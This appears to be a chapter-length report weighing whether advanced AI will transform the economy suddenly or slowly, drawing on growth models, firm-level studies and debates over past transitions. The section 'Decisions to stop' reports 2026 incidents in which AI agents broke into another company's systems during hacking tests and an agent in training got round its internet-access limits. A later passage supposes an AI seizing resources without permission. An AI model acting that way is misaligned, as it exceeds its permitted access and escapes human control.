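Vinding uses chess ratings, which predict how well players will score against one another, to test a picture of intelligence that Yudkowsky and others often present. In that picture, the least and most intelligent people are close together on a scale, and a superintelligence is far above both. A chess beginner starts at about 300 and an expert has at least 2,000. The highest human rating in his figures is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and estimates put perfect play at about 3,600. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Programmers also needed more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997, while the available computing power grew a millionfold.

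Vinding concedes that chess is a limited game. It has a highest possible standard of play, since a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve, and a careful opponent can often hold even a perfect player to a draw. Science and engineering have no known equivalent. A small gap in ratings can also be decisive in chess, where a player 700 points behind wins only about 1.5 per cent of the available points. The chess record is therefore good evidence that human ability covers a wide range and that machines may take a long time to cross it, but it provides little evidence about what lies beyond that range.

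### Chollet's argument about environment and civilisation

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, took the cultural argument further in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that a brain is part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that improving the brain alone soon brings little benefit. In his view, a person with a superb brain who grew up in a jungle without human company would be only a clever ape, and most people with very high IQs do nothing extraordinary because their circumstances limit them too. He noted that no human has ever designed a mind greater than their own, but thought that civilisation as a whole might gradually do so, with AI extending its abilities as books and computers had.

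Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees cannot make use of human civilisation even when they grow up in it. Psychologists have raised several in human homes, and none learned to speak more than a few words. Even if culture is what makes brains powerful, some brains can absorb more of it than others.

A machine can also sometimes do without human culture. AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It could learn this way because a computer can use the rules of Go to determine immediately and reliably who has won. Chollet's argument is strong where such feedback is slow or hard to get, as it was for Strain's men, and much weaker in fields where a computer can check the answer itself. His argument also concerns one mind improving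 alone. If it is civilisation that improves itself, adding millions of capable machines could speed up that improvement.

### AI systems as a population of learners

*What Makes Us Smart?* gives an account of innovation that can apply to any population that learns, though it does not discuss AI. Henrich and Muthukrishna say innovation depends on how many minds there are, how well they are connected, how faithfully they pass on what they know, and how differently they think.

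AI systems begin with an inheritance. A language model learns from more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and one participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that anyone could have got much out of the same program in 1950, without the internet to train it on. The culturalists can fairly claim this as evidence for their view. But it also means that an AI is not in the position of a lost explorer, since it starts with much of what the locals have written down. (It would probably know about nardoo, because people have written so much about Burke and Wills.)

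An AI inherits less of the knowledge that people have never written down. Countries usually develop new industries related to the ones they already have, and the researchers who found this pattern attribute it to know-how that people gain only through practice and from experienced colleagues. An AI may therefore be well prepared for mathematics and programming but still have a lot to learn in a factory.

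AI systems differ from people most in copying, because a copy of a trained AI loses none of its skill. In Henrich's Tasmanian formula, this reduces *a* to zero. But if every copy behaves identically, *b* is also zero, and the formula gives no progress however large *N* becomes. To make progress, the copies have to try different things and pass on whatever works. Adding learners also helps less than one might expect, because progress depends on the logarithm of *N*. Going from a thousand varied learners to a million adds only as much to each generation's progress as going from one to a thousand.

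Shorter generations help more. If a round of trying, comparing and copying takes a day instead of 25 years, about 9,000 rounds fit into one human generation. So the cultural account can predict a leap from AI, at least in work where a day is enough to find out what worked.

But sharing everything immediately could be a mistake. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T of 1908 was cheaper and went further, so almost everyone switched to petrol, and electric cars largely disappeared for a century. In experiments, groups divided into partly separate teams can do better than groups in which everyone sees everyone else's work, because the teams don't all settle on the first decent solution. A population of AI agents with the same training and a common memory might settle too early. Developers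 could reduce the risk by using different models or by keeping teams of agents apart for a while, and they could test the theory by varying the connections between a fixed number of agents.

The human evidence is weakest on how much the quality of individual minds matters, because it compares people whose brains are much alike. Even within that narrow range, groups whose members have higher IQs tend to solve problems somewhat better, although adding people who work well with others helps about as much. Nobody has yet observed a large, well-connected population whose members are each far more capable than any human.

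## The case that adoption, institutions and physical limits will set AI's pace

Even if AI systems come to invent things far faster than people do, the economy may take decades to put the inventions to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did, but only as fast as people can learn new habits, reorganise firms and rewrite laws. They think cleverer AI would not speed this up much.

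### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: invention, which produces new methods such as large language models; innovation, which turns the methods into products; and diffusion, the spread of their use through society. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of everything around them. The later stages may take much longer than invention.

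AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models are hard to test properly before use. The American company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

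Innovation is also slower where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and was better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions, which produced better data for the next version. But this took over two decades, because developers could not safely let the cars make millions of mistakes on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy.

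Access to a product also does not guarantee frequent use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most of them so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. A follow-up paper, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), adds that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. These figures are old by the standards of AI, and people may use newer systems much more.

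The guide also explains why the original essay barely discusses AI that improves itself. Many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious, and a better algorithm would not change that. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

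### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little to raise productivity for about forty years. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), and Narayanan and Kapoor use his account as a precedent for AI.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts near the ceiling. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Many of the first owners to switch to electricity replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, but gained little. The big improvement came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and build the factory around a production line. They also had to hire and train people differently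 and give them more autonomy. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had to find it by experiment.

AI differs from the dynamo in ways that could shorten the delay. Factory owners had good reason to keep a sound building until it wore out, whereas a firm can start using a new AI model on the day of its release. AI may also help people redesign their work, which a motor could not do. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

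The precedent of electricity also suggests that growth may change little even after the delay is over. Electrification transformed factories and daily life, but American income per person kept growing at much the same rate as before.

### How one slow step holds back the rest

Suppose a process takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days of the work instantly. The other 10 days remain, so the process runs ten times faster, and better AI can't speed it up further while those 10 days stay the same. If AI does its part only ten times faster, the process takes 19 days and runs about five times faster.

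The economist Charles Jones calls such steps weak links. In 2018 he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones published a model in which machines take over more and more tasks but the economy still needs the tasks that only people can do. Those tasks hold back growth however good the machines become, which would explain why growth has stayed steady through so much past automation. In the more recent *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that AI makes growth accelerate, but that weak links make the acceleration slow.

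Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how far output could rise before weak links stopped it. Their result can take this form:

increase in output = (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here *f* is the share of tasks that AI cannot do, and σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, with 0 meaning not at all. The formula assumes that AI does the other tasks in unlimited quantity and that everyone who used to do them moves to the tasks that are left.

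| Share of tasks AI cannot do | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 89-fold | 400-fold | 22,000-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold | 100-fold |

If tasks cannot substitute for one another (σ = 0) and AI automates all but a tenth of them, output rises tenfold because ten times as many people do the remaining work. If workers from the automated tasks couldn't do that work, output would not rise at all. For example, instant diagnoses would not let a hospital perform more operations with the same number of surgeons.

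Studies of how easily American firms substitute machines for workers put σ between 0.45 and 0.87, so Erdil and Besiroglu think the low values in the table are too pessimistic. That evidence is indirect because it concerns machines and workers in today's economy, while the formula needs a value for tasks in an economy where AI does most of them.

The increase also happens only once, so its effect on the growth rate depends on how long it takes. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold for explosive growth as Davidson, 30 per cent a year. At that rate the economy grows eightfold in eight years and a hundredfold in about seventeen and a half. If the hundredfold increase took fifty years, growth would average about 10 per cent a year, still far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

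The assumption that AI work is unlimited is also generous. If AI can only multiply the work done on each task by ten, output rises tenfold at most, even when AI can do every task. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. The amount of hardware has grown a great deal since then, but that growth depends on how much hardware people can build.

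### Energy, construction and consent

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and judge separately whether each would prevent it if AI could do nearly all human work.

They think natural resources leave plenty of room for growth. By their figures, sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and buildings and cities cover only 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if land use had to rise in proportion to output, output could grow more than sixtyfold, which would take about sixteen years at 30 per cent a year. These figures show how large the economy could become, but sunlight can't power a data centre until somebody has built the solar panels and power lines.

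Construction is therefore the harder limit. China's economy has grown by around 10 per cent a year for long periods and by about 15 per cent in single years. For explosive growth, the world economy would have to grow at roughly twice China's best rate. Erdil and Besiroglu find this believable because AI would help with the building. They conclude that shortages of land, energy and equipment might end explosive growth early but are unlikely to prevent it.

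They also consider it unlikely that governments will hold AI back for several decades. England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally, until Parliament repealed the bans. The temptation to evade restrictions on AI would be much greater because AI would be more valuable. However, the English bans were meant to keep the technology from foreigners, and anyone in England was free to use it. A law that requires a human doctor or judge to make the decision is easier to enforce, because hospitals and courts operate in public.

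Another objection is that AI will automate some kinds of work much later than others. If automation took eighty years and raised output 10,000-fold, growth would average only about 12 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation could take that long, and they expect most of the growth near the end. With σ at 1/2, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23 per cent, while going from 80 to 90 per cent automated quadruples it. Early growth could therefore be disappointing whether or not an explosion was coming. One might never come, because AI might never master the last tasks or people might refuse to give them up.

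Erdil and Besiroglu give less attention to experiments in their review. They consider the possibility that research has much lower returns than economists have estimated, and reply that a fast-growing AI workforce could raise output even without new technology. That answers an objection about how much research is needed, but some research is slow because its experiments take a long time. A trial of whether a drug improves survival after five years takes at least five years, however many researchers analyse the results.

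Erdil and Besiroglu call five of the nine objections unlikely to block explosive growth and the other four very unlikely, yet they put the overall chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, given AI that can do nearly all human work. If five objections were independent and each had only a 15 per cent chance of blocking explosive growth, there would still be a 56 per cent chance that at least one did. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true combined risk is lower than this kind of calculation implies, because the objections tend to be correlated. If advanced AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will help with most of the bottlenecks at once.

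### What firms have got from AI so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months, according to survey figures quoted in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. That is slow compared with the progress of the models but fast compared with electrification. The survey counts a firm as a user whether it has one employee trying a chatbot or has rebuilt its business around AI, so it doesn't measure how far firms have adapted.

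The most detailed evidence comes from a single software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check, and merging adds the changes to the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

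The developers had started using AI in different months. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after starting, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI and kept rising with experience. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

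Checking the code became the bottleneck. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were checking more code than people were. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, although serious software faults can take years to appear.

The results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The gains depended on practice, and they were largest in code started since 2022 and barely appeared in older code, much as electric motors helped new factories most. But a doubling in ten months is far quicker than the forty years the dynamo took, and the company got past its bottleneck by automating that too. However, the company was an unusually favourable setting, since it wanted to use AI and set no limit on spending for it. Because developers chose when to start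 using AI, He and colleagues are unsure exactly how much it raised output, though they are confident that it did.

AI can increase the amount of code written much more than the amount of software people use. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Weak links, the steps that AI does not speed up, could account for a gap of that size between coding and releases. If writing code were 36 per cent of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30 per cent. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests another limit, in how much new software people want or have time to use.

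### Decisions to stop

In 2026 the developers themselves slowed down several times. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

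A longer stop may have followed in September. An agent in training at OpenAI got round the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any work that let them use tools. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

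Computing power and ideas were available in each case, and a decision set the pace. The August pauses lasted weeks, so they are weak evidence for a delay of decades. A worldwide slowdown would normally require rival companies and governments to agree, and Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such an agreement would last. They left open whether companies would slow down without one. The pauses suggest that they might, at least briefly. If unreliable AI is dangerous to the company that runs it, each company has its own reason to stop, and OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped without a treaty. It is much less certain that they would stop for years while a competitor carried on.

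### Could AI build its own industry?

All these limits matter less if a superintelligence does not have to work through human firms. It could design robots that build factories, mines and power stations, which would produce more robots. Suppose this separate industry started at one ten-thousandth the size of the world's existing industry and doubled every year. It would catch up in a little over thirteen years, or in just over three if it doubled every three months, whether or not ordinary firms had learned to use AI.

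The doubling time is the main unknown. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of around $100,000 for a car-welding industrial robot, and they expect prices to fall as production grows. But they list the cost of building robots that can do most physical jobs as an open question. A robot industry doubles only as fast as its slowest essential part, so a shortage within the industry of transformers or refined metals, for example, would delay everything else.

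The scenario also assumes that AI can learn physical work without long practice in the world. *Lab vs. Life*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, mentions the suggestion that a superhuman programmer might have acquired general skills that let it advance quickly in other fields with little feedback. If so, AI could improve without each version first being widely used. The record of self-driving cars is evidence against this, though their software never had the abilities of a superhuman programmer.

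Finally, an AI needs land, minerals and electricity, which people must let it have or it must take. Laws and permits would restrain it only if it obeyed them. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. The same is true of an AI that acts without permission. Their guide treats the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so that a reader can accept one and reject the other. In this scenario, however, the economic argument depends on the safety argument, because adoption limits the pace only while people control what AI systems can build. Erdil and Besiroglu's reasoning suggests that if people lost that control, the usual statistics could also be misleading. Energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if gross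 world product, which depends on what people are willing to pay for, did not.

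## Were the past transitions sudden?

People who forecast a sudden leap from AI and people who forecast a slow one both cite the speed of earlier transitions. Everyone agrees that the world economy grew much faster in 1950 than in 1600, but people disagree about whether growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years before then.

Hanson (2000) divides history into growth modes, each with a constant growth rate, and the rate jumps at the start of farming and again at the start of industry. Kremer and Roodman describe a feedback loop in which the growth rate rises continually, apart from random setbacks. Others see a single break, which Equitable Growth's *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* puts at about 1750. On this view, economic change before then was so slow that historians had to look at 500 years or more to see any, and most of what they saw was cyclical.

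The best period for testing these views runs from about 5000 BC, when people in several regions were already farming, to AD 1500. Only the feedback-loop view predicts that the growth rate rose throughout that period.

### The population figures

Ben Garfinkel tried to test the feedback loop in his 2020 review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He examined the population estimates Kremer had used and newer ones based on radiocarbon dates and genetics. He found "very little empirical support" for a long acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, and he considers most of the data extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

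The rival models depend on much the same guesses about past populations. Kremer took his figures for the period after 10,000 BC from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman took his population figures from the atlas too, and De Long's output series, which Hanson used, relies on Kremer's population growth rates. Agreement between two of these models about the ancient world therefore doesn't confirm either one. Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but the compilers often copied or adjusted one another's figures. He takes his margins of error from a database built for climate research, which gives 25 per cent either way for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

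The figures for the hunting period are weaker still. Hanson's estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for land area and population density and got 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake.

Garfinkel fitted a formula like Roodman's to Kremer's kind of data, with population *P* in place of output:

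growth rate of population = *a* × *P*^*b*

Here *a* is a constant, and *b* is 1 in Kremer's model. Garfinkel started the data series at 10,000 BC and added later estimates one at a time. The value of *b* was not clearly above zero until the data reached about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, *b* was above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BC.

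In Kremer's table, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 5 million in 5000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 610 million in 1700. Average growth was therefore about 0.004 per cent a year from 10,000 to 5000 BC, 0.07 per cent from 5000 BC to AD 1, and 0.075 per cent from AD 1 to 1700. On these averages, growth rose sharply once, some time after 5000 BC, and then hardly changed for more than six thousand years.

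With different periods, growth still appears to accelerate. It averaged 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.061 per cent from AD 1 to 1500. But Paul Christiano, in the discussion under the review, agreed with Garfinkel that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for AD 1 could account for this. If 255 million people were alive then instead of 170 million, growth slowed from an average of 0.042 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.034 per cent after it. An error of that size is well within the 75 per cent margin.

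Adding the industrial era to the data does not settle whether the transitions were sudden. Garfinkel points out that if a population didn't grow at all until 1700 and then grew at a steady 2 per cent a year, his formula would still give a *b* above zero. A positive *b* for the whole record shows only that the growth rate rose at some point, which everyone already agreed on.

### The replies from Christiano and Roodman

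Christiano thinks that people who throw out bad data should return to what they would have believed without it. He thinks this favours continuous acceleration with random variation, which needs fewer assumptions than two separate jumps. He suspects that people take the two jumps seriously mainly because of folklore about revolutions, which is no more reliable than the ancient population figures. He sees a reason to expect only one jump, at the start of farming. The amount of food people grow can keep increasing, while the amount they find stays roughly the same, so the total should grow faster once farming provides a large share of it.

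Christiano also objects to giving every year of history the same weight. If an economy's chance of speeding up depends on how much it has grown, a few decades of fast growth offer as many chances as a millennium in which the economy barely doubles. He therefore gives the 500 years after 1500 about as much weight as the 11,500 years before them. The growth rate rose fairly continuously for most of those 500 years, as he would expect. Garfinkel replied that it would also have risen during a one-off transition that took a few centuries. Garfinkel is right that this period fits both views, though it is evidence against an abrupt jump.

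AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives some support to continuous acceleration. The group, which studies the future of AI, projected De Long's output series forward from different periods to see when output would become infinite. Growth between about AD 1 and 500 implied a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 implied about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implied the late twentieth century. These dates are surprisingly close for projections that start more than a thousand years apart. However, the early projections depend on the same doubtful population figures, and growth since 1950 has fallen far behind the trend.

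Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *b* was 1, although any value above zero means that growth accelerates. Garfinkel accepted this. His range for *b* on the data up to 1700, from about −0.2 to 0.5, is compatible with either no acceleration or mild acceleration.

Some of the best evidence against a smooth curve comes from Roodman's own model. When fitted to data up to 1700, it underestimates output in 1820. This miss proves little by itself, because even a correct model would miss by that much about one time in ten (p ≈ 0.1). But a correct model's errors should be scattered at random, and Roodman's rise steadily from 1820 to 1913 and fall steadily from 1960.

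The model fits income per person even worse. When Roodman fitted it to those figures, the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BC. Total output before industrialization can seem to accelerate gently because population was growing, but income per person hardly rose until a few centuries ago and then rose very fast.

### Why Garfinkel prefers a single transition

Garfinkel tentatively favours the view that there was a one-off change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, partly because nearly all the prominent economic historians he has read describe it that way. He also thinks that growth had different sources before industrialization than after it. In China between about AD 200 and 1800, for example, much of the growth came from new crops and newly cleared land, and little from better machines.

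Garfinkel's strongest argument is that the Industrial Revolution was so local. If growth depended mainly on how many people were having ideas, it should have taken off first in a very populous country. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, but most historians think it made little technological progress in the same period. Modern countries also grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to their size. South Korea's economy grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's for long periods, because bad institutions held the North back. Garfinkel finds it plausible that a similar barrier once held back every country, and that growth surged where the barrier disappeared.

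Christiano replied that a model of world growth over ten thousand years has random variation of about 500 years, so it can't predict which country would industrialise first. China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, and he thought China might well have had its own industrial revolution within a few centuries. Garfinkel attributes the increase largely to maize and potatoes, which came from the Americas and grew on land too poor for rice or wheat. By one estimate, Chinese incomes fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, so population growth did not bring faster progress. Christiano conceded that the surge was probably temporary, but still thought China could have started growing rapidly again within another 500 years or so. Nobody can check this, because Britain industrialised first and changed other countries' prospects.

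### Growth rates of foragers and farmers

Archaeologists can use radiocarbon dates to estimate population changes without relying on guesses about how many people were alive. They collect dates for charcoal, bones and other remains from a region, and assume that periods with more people left more remains. They often correct for the loss of older material, which is more likely to have decayed or washed away.

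In most of the graphs Garfinkel found, population rises sharply within a few thousand years, often around the time intensive farming began in the region, and then levels off or falls. During these surges, population grew about as fast as world population is usually estimated to have grown between AD 1 and 1500. This suggests that growth came in regional bursts. However, Garfinkel worked from published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own. Christiano said he had simulated populations that accelerate continuously but irregularly, and that individual runs looked much like these graphs. He also doubted that radiocarbon dates track population reliably when people are changing how they live, since the kinds of remains they leave may change too.

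The genetic estimates turned out to be less useful. They measure effective population size, which reflects how much genetic diversity a population has kept. If one tribe with better technology wipes out another, effective population size can fall while the number of people rises. After a reader pointed this out, Garfinkel agreed that the estimates probably provide little evidence of how many people were alive.

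Archaeologists disagree about whether early farming raised population growth at all. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016), H. Jabran Zahid and colleagues found that populations worldwide grew by about 0.04 per cent a year for most of the Holocene, the warm period that began about 12,000 years ago, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, welcomed the study as a sign that careful work with radiocarbon dates can give reliable results. A later review, *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, also says that farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to detect until the middle of the Holocene. That roughly agrees with Kremer's table, in which growth rises only after 5000 BC.

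Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* that population growth sped up after farming arrived. Radiocarbon dates pointed to faster growth, and young people made up a larger share of the skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries, which happens when women have more children. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that population in the central Mediterranean rose markedly when farming began about 8,100 years ago and peaked only 600 years later.

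Both findings could be right if early farmers multiplied quickly for a few centuries and then stopped. *A model of long-term population growth* describes such a pattern, with births and deaths moving back towards balance within a few centuries of the change. It also notes that long periods of growth, interrupted by declines, occurred on nearly every continent, among foragers as well as farmers. Part of the rise in early farming populations may also have come at the expense of foragers, in which case it overstates the growth of the whole population. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* reproduces the radiocarbon record in Denmark, Japan and Iberia with a model in which contact with farmers reduces the number of foragers.

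The 0.04 per cent figure is also easy to misread as steady growth. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) compares it with censuses of recent foragers, whose numbers mostly grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year. Such growth could not have continued for long, since at 1 per cent a band of 100 people would become billions in under two thousand years. Tallavaara and Jørgensen think populations repeatedly grew quickly and then crashed. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Scandinavia, from a time when they still lived mainly by hunting, show growth of 1 to 3 per cent a year and several collapses. One collapse, around 1650, followed rapid growth and came with complaints of hunger and scarce game.

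To see whether radiocarbon dates could reveal short-term swings in population, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a foraging population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years. They drew 5,000 dates from it and analysed them in the usual way. The results showed the long-term average, including large and lasting steps in it, but not the swings. Radiocarbon dates can therefore show that a region came to support more people, but not how fast the population grew at the time.

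Tallavaara and Jørgensen also argue that forager populations can keep growing over the long term only if their environment becomes more productive. If so, foragers and early farmers may have grown similarly in number partly because a better climate helped both. Farming could still have made a difference, since farmers could keep raising the yield of their land after the climate had stopped improving.

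### How fast Britain industrialised

Britain's written records are far better, and they have made its Industrial Revolution look less sudden. In the 1960s the economists Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per person grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831. Nick Crafts and Knick Harley, who restated their case in *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992), estimated about 0.5 per cent. Income would double in about 44 years at the older rate and about 140 years at the newer one.

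The difference comes largely from the weight given to the famous industries. Cotton and iron grew very quickly but were a small part of the economy, and many other trades changed little. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most people worked on the land. A rapid change in technology can therefore look slow in the growth record until the industries that use it become large.

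*When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), by the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity over such a long period. After the Black Death, for example, wages rose because fewer workers shared the same land. The economists allow for this by estimating how wages usually changed with population, and they attribute the remaining long-term rise to productivity. They find no productivity growth before 1600, then about 2 per cent a decade until 1800, and about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

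English productivity had been growing for a century and a half before the usual starting date of the Industrial Revolution, but there is no sign that growth sped up as early as the Middle Ages. The size of the later increase in growth is less certain. A 2021 draft of the paper estimated that productivity growth rose from 4 to 18 per cent a decade. The final version attributes much of the faster growth in output to the declining importance of land, which had limited production when most work was farming.

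Whether living standards appear to have risen suddenly or gradually also depends on which goods are priced. Howes cites figures from the economic historian Gregory Clark that measure the purchasing power of English wages in two ways. Based on the prices of what a farm labourer bought at the time, workers did not live better than in the Middle Ages until the nineteenth century, but their living standards improved steadily from about 1500 if the goods are those a middle-class American buys today.

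### Sudden compared with what?

Measured in years, industry arrived far faster than farming. The usual dates for the British Industrial Revolution span 80 years, about one lifetime. Farming took some 5,000 years, or about 200 generations, to go from the first crops to the largest part of the world economy in Hanson's fit, so nobody could have noticed the whole change.

Hanson compares the length of each transition with the economy's doubling time before it. The table shows each length as a share of that doubling time. The last column shows how long a transition would take today if it lasted the same share of a 20-year doubling time.

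| Transition | Length | Doubling time before it | Length ÷ doubling time | Equivalent today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, 10,000 to 4900 BC | 5,100 years | 224,000 years (Hanson) | 0.02 | Half a year |
| Farming, same dates | 5,100 years | 1,700 years (foragers growing 0.04% a year) | 3 | 60 years |
| Industry in Britain, 1760 to 1840 | 80 years | 909 years (Hanson, whole world) | 0.09 | Under 2 years |
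| Industry worldwide, 1600 to 1950 | 350 years | 909 years (Hanson) | 0.4 | 8 years |

Farming was the more sudden of the two transitions on Hanson's figures, but very gradual if the radiocarbon figure for foragers is used instead. Hanson's doubling time for foragers is an average over nearly two million years, while the radiocarbon figure applies to the warmer millennia in which farming began. Foragers could not have doubled every 1,700 years for long, or they would have filled the world many times over. But if population growth had already picked up when the climate improved, farming was not the sudden break from near-stagnation that Hanson's model implies.

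The dates chosen for the industrial transition matter almost as much. Garfinkel thinks the growth rate of total world output rose from about 1600 until the middle of the twentieth century, which makes the transition over four times as long as the usual British dates do. The figures in the last column range from half a year to 60 years, depending on choices the evidence does not settle, so they are a poor guide to how long a leap from AI would take.

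### Jumps in single technologies

Much more abrupt changes have occurred in particular technologies. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) describes the first nuclear weapons as the clearest case. A weight of explosive that could destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy a little over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. Explosive power per unit of weight had doubled fewer than two times in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once, which Grace counts as roughly 6,000 years of progress.

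That figure assumes that explosives had been improving by a constant percentage. If they had instead improved by a constant amount each century, the same jump would equal about five million years of progress. When AI Impacts later looked at explosive power per dollar, it found no clear jump, because the first bombs were very expensive.

Grace's second example is superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance but only when very cold. In 1986 researchers discovered a new class that worked at higher temperatures than most physicists had thought possible. She equates the discovery with about 150 years of progress.

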